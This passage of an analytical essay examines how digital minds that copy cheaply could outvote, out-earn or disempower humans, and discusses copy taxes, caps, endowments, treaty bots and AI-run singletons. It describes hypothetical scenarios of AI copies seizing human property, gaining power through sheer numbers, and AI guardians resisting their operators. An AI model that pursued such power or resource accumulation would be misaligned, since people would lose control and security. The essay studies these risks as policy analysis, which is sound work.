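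Legislators mostly worry about liability. The sponsor of Oklahoma's ban wanted to prevent companies from blaming accidents on their software. Rost accepts that concern but objects that none of the laws or bills has an expiry date or a scheduled review. He suggests that Oklahoma could have made its ban expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it.

By contrast, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes scholars who would give AI agents a status like that of a corporation, because an agent that can earn and lose money has a reason to work productively and safely. The post also raises the objection that personhood would let AI systems legally accumulate resources and concentrate power, and takes no side. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects some form of AI personhood to win political recognition eventually.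 He argues that law develops by analogy and that the rights of corporations offer an obvious one. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an essay on the California Law Review website, finds that legislators in Idaho and Utah defined personhood by human genetics, although both states already recognise corporations as persons.

Corporations also limit how much protection the bans can give. A company in which agents do nearly all the work can already own land, power stations and data centres, and reinvest everything it earns. If all its shareholders were human, the human ownership share by legal title would remain 100 per cent. But humans would still control the resources only if the shareholders could make the company pay out its earnings or change its plans.

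### Hardware is still expanding

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic thinks shortages of energy and chips are unlikely to slow progress because it has not seen progress level off so far. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the growth in investment also suggests that the economy is far from saturation.

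While the stock of machines grows, a model's share of them can fall even if it keeps as many copies. OpenAI retired models because of a shortage that it could expect to ease as it built more data centres. If Anthropic wants more than 30,000 agents, it can order more machines, but once the stock stops growing it would have to take machines from some other use.

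## Arguments about votes, transfers and limits on copying

The copies in the worked economy spend their whole wage on running costs, so they cannot buy the humans' titles. They could still gain resources through politics. If a state gives every person one vote and an equal benefit, a group gains power and income as it grows, and copies can multiply faster than any human group. No state gives digital agents votes or benefits today. But if some digital minds come to deserve the same consideration as people, they could gain a larger claim on property by becoming more numerous.

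### One copy, one vote

If 10,000 copies and 100 humans could vote, the humans would have 1 per cent of the votes. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would then give digital minds political control, including over transfer payments and the system of property rights. The majority could legally tax away all the rent and share it equally, which would cut the income of the humans who own a fifth of the resource from 20 each to about 1.

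An owner of copies could create voters, whereas parties in a human democracy have to persuade them. At saturation this would be cheap, because a copy's wage already covers its cost. Suppose an owner subsidises each of their copies by 0.01 a year. These copies would displace others, as the cheaper lineage did. Once the owner had 5,051 copies, they would control a majority of the 10,100 votes, and the subsidy would cost about 51 a year, or half a per cent of total rent.

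Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the principle of "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. They offer all their propositions tentatively, as a basis for discussion.

One modification is to make an original share its vote with its copies. If an original made 99 copies, each of the hundred would have a hundredth of a vote, so copying would gain it nothing. The humans could still lose, because if each of the 100 humans and each of the roughly 1,000 lineages that Hanson expects had one vote, the humans would have 9 per cent of the votes instead of 1 per cent.

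Tying votes to lineages also requires defining a lineage. A developer could retrain a copy slightly and register it as a new mind with its own vote. If the law counted every modified descendant as part of the original lineage, millions of agents who disagreed with one another might have to share one vote. In 1994, Hanson expected that the rule of one man, one vote would need substantial changes, though he thought large families of copies would have obvious candidates to represent them in legislatures.

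### An equal basic income

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. People often propose it as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. Shulman and Bostrom object that if digital minds have as strong a claim to the payment as humans, their growing numbers would quickly exhaust the money. An equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the smaller amount a digital mind needs.

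Suppose a government taxes the whole rent of 10,000 and divides it equally among the 10,000 copies and 100 humans. Each receives 0.99 a year. Suppose also that a human needs 5 a year for food and housing, and that new hardware has just cut a copy's running cost to 0.5. The payment then covers almost twice a copy's costs but only a fifth of a human's. A human with no other income would starve.

The payment would not stay at 0.99. A copy that receives both a wage and a basic income has more than it needs, so it can pay for another copy or repay an investor who does. Copying therefore resumes and continues until the wage and the payment together just cover a copy's running cost.

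| | Running cost 1, at first | Running cost 1, after copying | Running cost 0.5, after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 10,000 | about 39,900 | about 159,900 |
| Wage per copy | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Total rent, all paid out | 10,000 | about 20,000 | about 40,000 |
| Basic income per head | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Human headcount share | 1% | 0.25% | 0.06% |

With the running cost at 1, output doubles, but nearly all of it goes to running the copies, and each human receives a tenth of what they need. The human share of headcount falls by three quarters, even though technology and resources have not changed, because the taxed rent now pays for more copies.

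Shulman and Bostrom also consider dividing the money according to how much good it does. This would be worse for humans, because the same sum might support a digital mind for a year but a human for only a day. They conclude that a government would have to favour humans over minds with equal moral status and greater need, restrict digital reproduction, or do some of both. Very large human families would eventually make a basic income unaffordable too, but this would take many generations.

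A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, replies that equal treatment need not mean equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits that other citizens cannot claim, and few people consider this unfair. By the same reasoning, a government could pay humans more because they need more. In the worked economy, paying 5 to each of the 100 humans would cost 500, a twentieth of the original rent. If the copies shared the rest, they would multiply to about 39,000, and each human would still receive 5.

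This is a good answer to the claim that fairness alone would starve humans. But the humans would live on a payment that a majority could vote to reduce, and the copies would have a reason to reduce it, since the same 500 could support about 900 more of them. The post also points out that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to support than people. Unless copies cost much less to support, an equal payment would not favour them over humans in this way.

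### Minds that gain more from each unit

Shulman and Bostrom think some digital minds could have a stronger moral claim to resources than humans do. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being.

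Digital minds might become super-beneficiaries in several ways besides being cheap to run. On faster hardware, a mind could have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Its designers could also give it more pleasure than human biology allows. Evolution probably made pain more intense than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal matters as much. Designers would not have to copy that imbalance. They could also make minds with preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

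A strict utilitarian would have to give such minds everything and let humanity die out if people were no longer useful. Most moral theories do not demand this. Many treat giving away one's own property as generous but optional, and taking other people's as wrong. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that even common principles, such as equal access to benefits, political equality and the freedom to reproduce, would lead to serious conflicts with human interests.

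People might defend special treatment for humans by arguing that communities may favour their own members, as states do when they help their own citizens before poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a digital mind working as someone's adviser or assistant may belong to that person's community more than a stranger on another continent does. They also warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans.

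Shulman and Bostrom include fast reproduction among the routes to super-beneficiary status. The Effective Altruism Forum post objects that large numbers show only that digital minds would enjoy most of the world's well-being, not that they would use resources more efficiently. This difference matters at saturation because the number of minds a fixed resource can support depends on how much of it each mind uses. The moral claim then depends on each mind's resource use and how good its life is, and nobody has measured either for a digital mind.

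### The proposed bargain

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. They suggest the last as a compromise. For someone who cares only about total well-being, it is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For an ordinary human, it might be 90 per cent as good as owning everything, because an economy of digital minds would be so much richer than today's. Both sides should therefore prefer it to a gamble on winning or losing everything.

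The forum post says the 90 per cent figure needs more argument. Presumably the idea is that very rich people gain little from more wealth, but Bostrom suggested in an earlier paper that humans might find expensive new ways to live much better. The bargain also depends on how rich the world is when growth stops. In the example economy, 0.01 per cent of the rent is 1 unit a year, or 0.01 for each of the 100 humans. Total rent would have to be 500 times as large, or 5 million, for that share to keep them all alive at 5 each.

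In *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman suggest three larger minimums: everybody should have at least a fantastically good life, everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, and present-day humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, such as 10 per cent. They present the case as weaker for the more generous minimums.

However large the human share is, it lasts only if the side that later becomes stronger respects it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who lead good lives, want to preserve the arrangement, and design their successors to want the same. They recognise that this resembles genetically engineering children to be loyal, which many people would find wrong, but they see two differences. Programmers must give a mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes to chance, and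 a digital mind may not suffer the inner conflict that an engineered child might. They compare the protected humans to other minorities that societies support at some expense, including disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

Selection need not remove this loyalty, because a copy that would vote to protect the humans' rent earns about the same wage as one that would vote to seize it. The danger comes from owners who would profit from seizure and could pay to replace loyal voters with disloyal ones.

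### Owners whom nobody needs

Even if copies cannot vote, people's property titles might lose their force. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people largely because they depend on people's work and cooperation. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and workers spend that income on what they want. Governments need taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments paid for schools and extended voting rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing armies.

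If machines supplied the work, governments would lose some of their reasons to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues describe the effect on taxes, security and law. A government that taxed AI companies would depend less on its citizens' prosperity. Automated forces might obey an order to fire on a crowd that human soldiers could refuse. If AI systems wrote and interpreted the laws, people might not understand their own court cases.

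In the worked example, the land register would still record the humans' 20 per cent, but the police and judges who enforced it might no longer answer to them. In the milder version, people stay wealthy but lose influence, while in the worse one they cannot afford land, energy or food. Redistribution doesn't remove the problem, because people would then rely on payments from a state that does not depend on them.

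Kulveit and colleagues support the argument with the example of rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or other resources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but it still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers. Nobody has observed a state that needs none of its people, so the comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

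*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while states still needed human officials and soldiers, humans would keep the protection that comes from being needed. But if machines can do those jobs more cheaply, they would probably be doing them by the time technology reached its limits.

Hanson's view that integrated groups rarely turn on one another implies that property could be safe even if its owners were not useful. One of his examples was the older generation, whose children still pay for Social Security, the American state pension, although pensioners do little paid work.

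But pensioners also vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old. Most digital agents will never become human, so they have no such reason to be generous to humans. Emulations might have a weaker reason, since they would remember being human or have relatives who still were. The boundary between humans and machines is clearer than one based on height, so digital owners could seize human property without raising much doubt about their own titles. Hanson's mechanism would be stronger if seizing human property also harmed many digital agents, for example those that had lent money to humans or owned shares in the same companies.

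Speed makes protection by custom harder to rely on, as Caplan argued about emulations. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if a society ran at digital speed and still had wars, revolutions and seizures of property as often per year of experience as in human history, nobody could expect to live through a normal human lifespan safely. If such an upheaval came once every 200 years of experience and the society ran 100 times as fast as ours, a human who lived for 80 calendar years would face 40 of them. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that humans would need extremely stable peace and protection of property.

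### Taxes and caps on copying

Governments could also try to limit the number of copies directly. Hanson, who opposes banning copying, wrote that if politicians were forced to act, they should tax uploads and copies and give the money to those who would otherwise lose. In the example economy, a tax of 0.1 a year on each copy would raise the wage at which copying stops from 1 to 1.1. A cap of 2,500 copies would raise the wage to 2, and employers would pay up to 1 a year for each permit to run a copy. In the table, all revenue from the tax or permits is assumed to go to the 100 humans.

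| | No limit | Tax of 0.1 per copy | Cap of 2,500 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 10,000 | about 8,260 | 2,500 |
| Output | 20,000 | about 18,180 | 10,000 |
| Total rent | 10,000 | about 9,090 | 5,000 |
| Tax or permit revenue | 0 | about 830 | 2,500 |
| Humans' income, including a fifth of the rent | 2,000 | about 2,640 | 3,500 |
| Other owners' income | 8,000 | about 7,270 | 4,000 |
| Yearly gain from hiding one copy | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
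| Human headcount share | 1% | 1.2% | 3.8% |

The tax hardly changes the human share of headcount, but it would keep all 100 humans alive even if they owned nothing, since it raises more than 8 for each of them. The cap raises the human share of headcount much more, but the other owners also lose much more, so they would have a strong reason to repeal it or get around it. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about limits on AI, such as rules that would stop AI systems from owning assets. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the value it sacrifices. They add that if only some countries adopt limits, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence.

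A tax on rent can support humans without reducing the number of copies. A tax or cap on copying makes more sense if the aim is to keep humans from being outnumbered.

### Requiring an endowment for every copy

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on copying by comparing it to human reproduction. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely restrict reproduction, since a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt the welfare system. Parents might need a permit or a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce like that, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

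A bond could also be an endowment that the copy keeps. At a yield of 2 per cent, titles worth 50 would permanently cover a copy's running cost of 1 a year. Endowing all 10,000 copies this way would take titles worth 500,000, which is the price of the whole resource. The copies would be secure, but nobody else would own any of the resource. A smaller endowment of 5 per copy would give the copies a tenth of it.

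The rule's effect would depend on who paid for the endowment. If a copy could repay its creator from its wages, the endowment would amount to a loan, and copying would continue much as before. If the law forbade repayment, investors would lose money on every copy, and only people who wanted a copy for its own sake would create one. Copying would then stop well short of 10,000, and the wage would stay above running cost. Endowed copies could also sell their titles or divide them among copies of their own, so the rule would have to apply to every generation.

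### Hanson's case against restrictions

Hanson expected restrictions on copying to fail, and to do harm if they succeeded. He argued that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, some country would develop uploads anyway, and that even a world government might miss copying hidden with cryptography. The temptation to copy secretly depends on the rule. In the table, a hidden copy gains only 0.1 a year under a light tax but doubles its operator's money under the cap.

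Restrictions would also waste wealth. Hanson thought a tax on copies would slow growth, although wealth would still grow faster than in a world without uploads. After saturation the loss no longer compounds. In the example, the tax costs humans and other owners together about 90 units a year for as long as it is in force, and the cap costs them 2,500. Delaying uploading before saturation could be more harmful. Hanson argued that if politics held it back while computers improved, the first uploads would be cheaper to copy and faster to run, so a few early lineages would take an even larger share of the jobs.

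Hanson also objects to treating the lower income per copy as a harm, because an upload that chooses to make many poorer copies resembles a parent who prefers the expense of children to a life of leisure. He noted that if each copy is counted separately, a tax on copies paid to ordinary humans would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He has since written that attempts to keep digital minds servile to humans look like slavery to him.

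Whether the tax takes from the poor depends on the stage of the economy. At saturation, landowners bear it, and the agents who lose are the 1,740 copies that nobody runs. While copies still earn more than they cost to run, they could bear the tax themselves. Bostrom and Shulman also think free choice may not be enough to protect digital minds, since an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted such workers. A limit on copying might protect digital minds as well as humans.

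### Whether anyone can control the competition

Most of these rules fail if a competitor can ignore them. Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, examines this problem in general in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which spread without anyone deciding that humanity should farm. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers won the fights over territory.

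Assadi sees three conditions that might prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or technology that gives defenders a large advantage over attackers. If an evolutionary future is certain without all three, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

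Someone who thought each of these was 70 per cent likely would have to put the chance of an evolutionary future at 34 per cent or more. Assadi gives no estimates of his own, but argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility needs to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. He adds that the conditions make choice possible but do not guarantee it.

Assadi also expects competition to shape institutions more after technology stops changing. Today the most advantageous practices change before less successful ones have time to disappear. In a static world, selection could keep acting on the same differences for as long as the world lasted. This is a reason to doubt that countries with different rules on copying would coexist forever, even though neither could outgrow the other. For example, a country whose wage floor halved its rent would have half as much rent to spend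 on defence as an otherwise identical country without that wage floor.

Coordination without a government can work on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered locations, drew lots for them, and moved along one place each day so that everybody got a turn at the best ones. They monitored one another and needed no outside enforcer. But an illegal copy in a data centre is much harder to see than a boat in the wrong place. Bostrom and Shulman propose digital inspectors with full access to private computers, who would report any crime and forget everything else they had seen.

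Rivals must also trust each other to keep an agreement after their relative strength changes. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory in that proportion, but the first country would then be stronger and could demand more. Humans who gave up part of their property in return for peace with digital owners would face the same risk.

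Assadi, like Bostrom and Shulman, discusses treaty bots, machines that the parties build together to enforce an agreement. The less sophisticated party may be unable to find a trap in the design. Assadi cites a 2015 contest whose entrants wrote software to check whether an object was a nuclear weapon. The winning program looked sound but could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a weapon, which would have let a country claim credit for weapons it had not dismantled. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less sophisticated party should design the bot and the more sophisticated one inspect it, but this works only if the less sophisticated party can design one.

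### A singleton, and rules that last

Bostrom's singleton would avoid these problems between rivals, because nobody outside it could undercut its rules. It could set a single worldwide cap on copying, or tax all rent and guarantee each human 5 a year. Assadi doubts that a singleton would be easy to create or keep. Existing international bodies mostly rely on incentives such as aid and access to markets. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time left before Earth stops supporting life.

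The greatest danger is that the singleton would mistreat people. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable. At saturation, a repressive government would lose little by forbidding change, because there is no further progress to be made. Hanson has suggested that a world government without competitors might decay, as companies and legal systems tend to.

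Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that advanced AI could make such arrangements last far longer than any human institution, because institutions run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions. *What is lock-in?* connects this to Bostrom's idea using Jess Riedel's definition, under which a singleton run by AI with unchanging values locks those values in.

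Assadi explains why AI might make this possible. People die, and their successors often disagree with them, but an AI system need not age. Error correction could preserve its instructions, and operators could restore an earlier version if its goals drifted. This would appeal to humans who do not copy themselves, because the guardian would apply the same rule about their titles in every century. But operators who can restore an old version can also install a new one, so the guardian would need protection from them too.

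The same methods would preserve a bad rule just as well. Bostrom and Shulman note that exact copies of committed minds could enforce minority rights, tyrannical rule or a ban on war. They advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, before there has been time for reflection. That caution is in tension with their call for extremely stable protection of property. Humans would have little security as a small minority if later voters could amend the constitution, but a constitution that nobody can amend would also preserve any mistake about which digital minds deserve votes or support.
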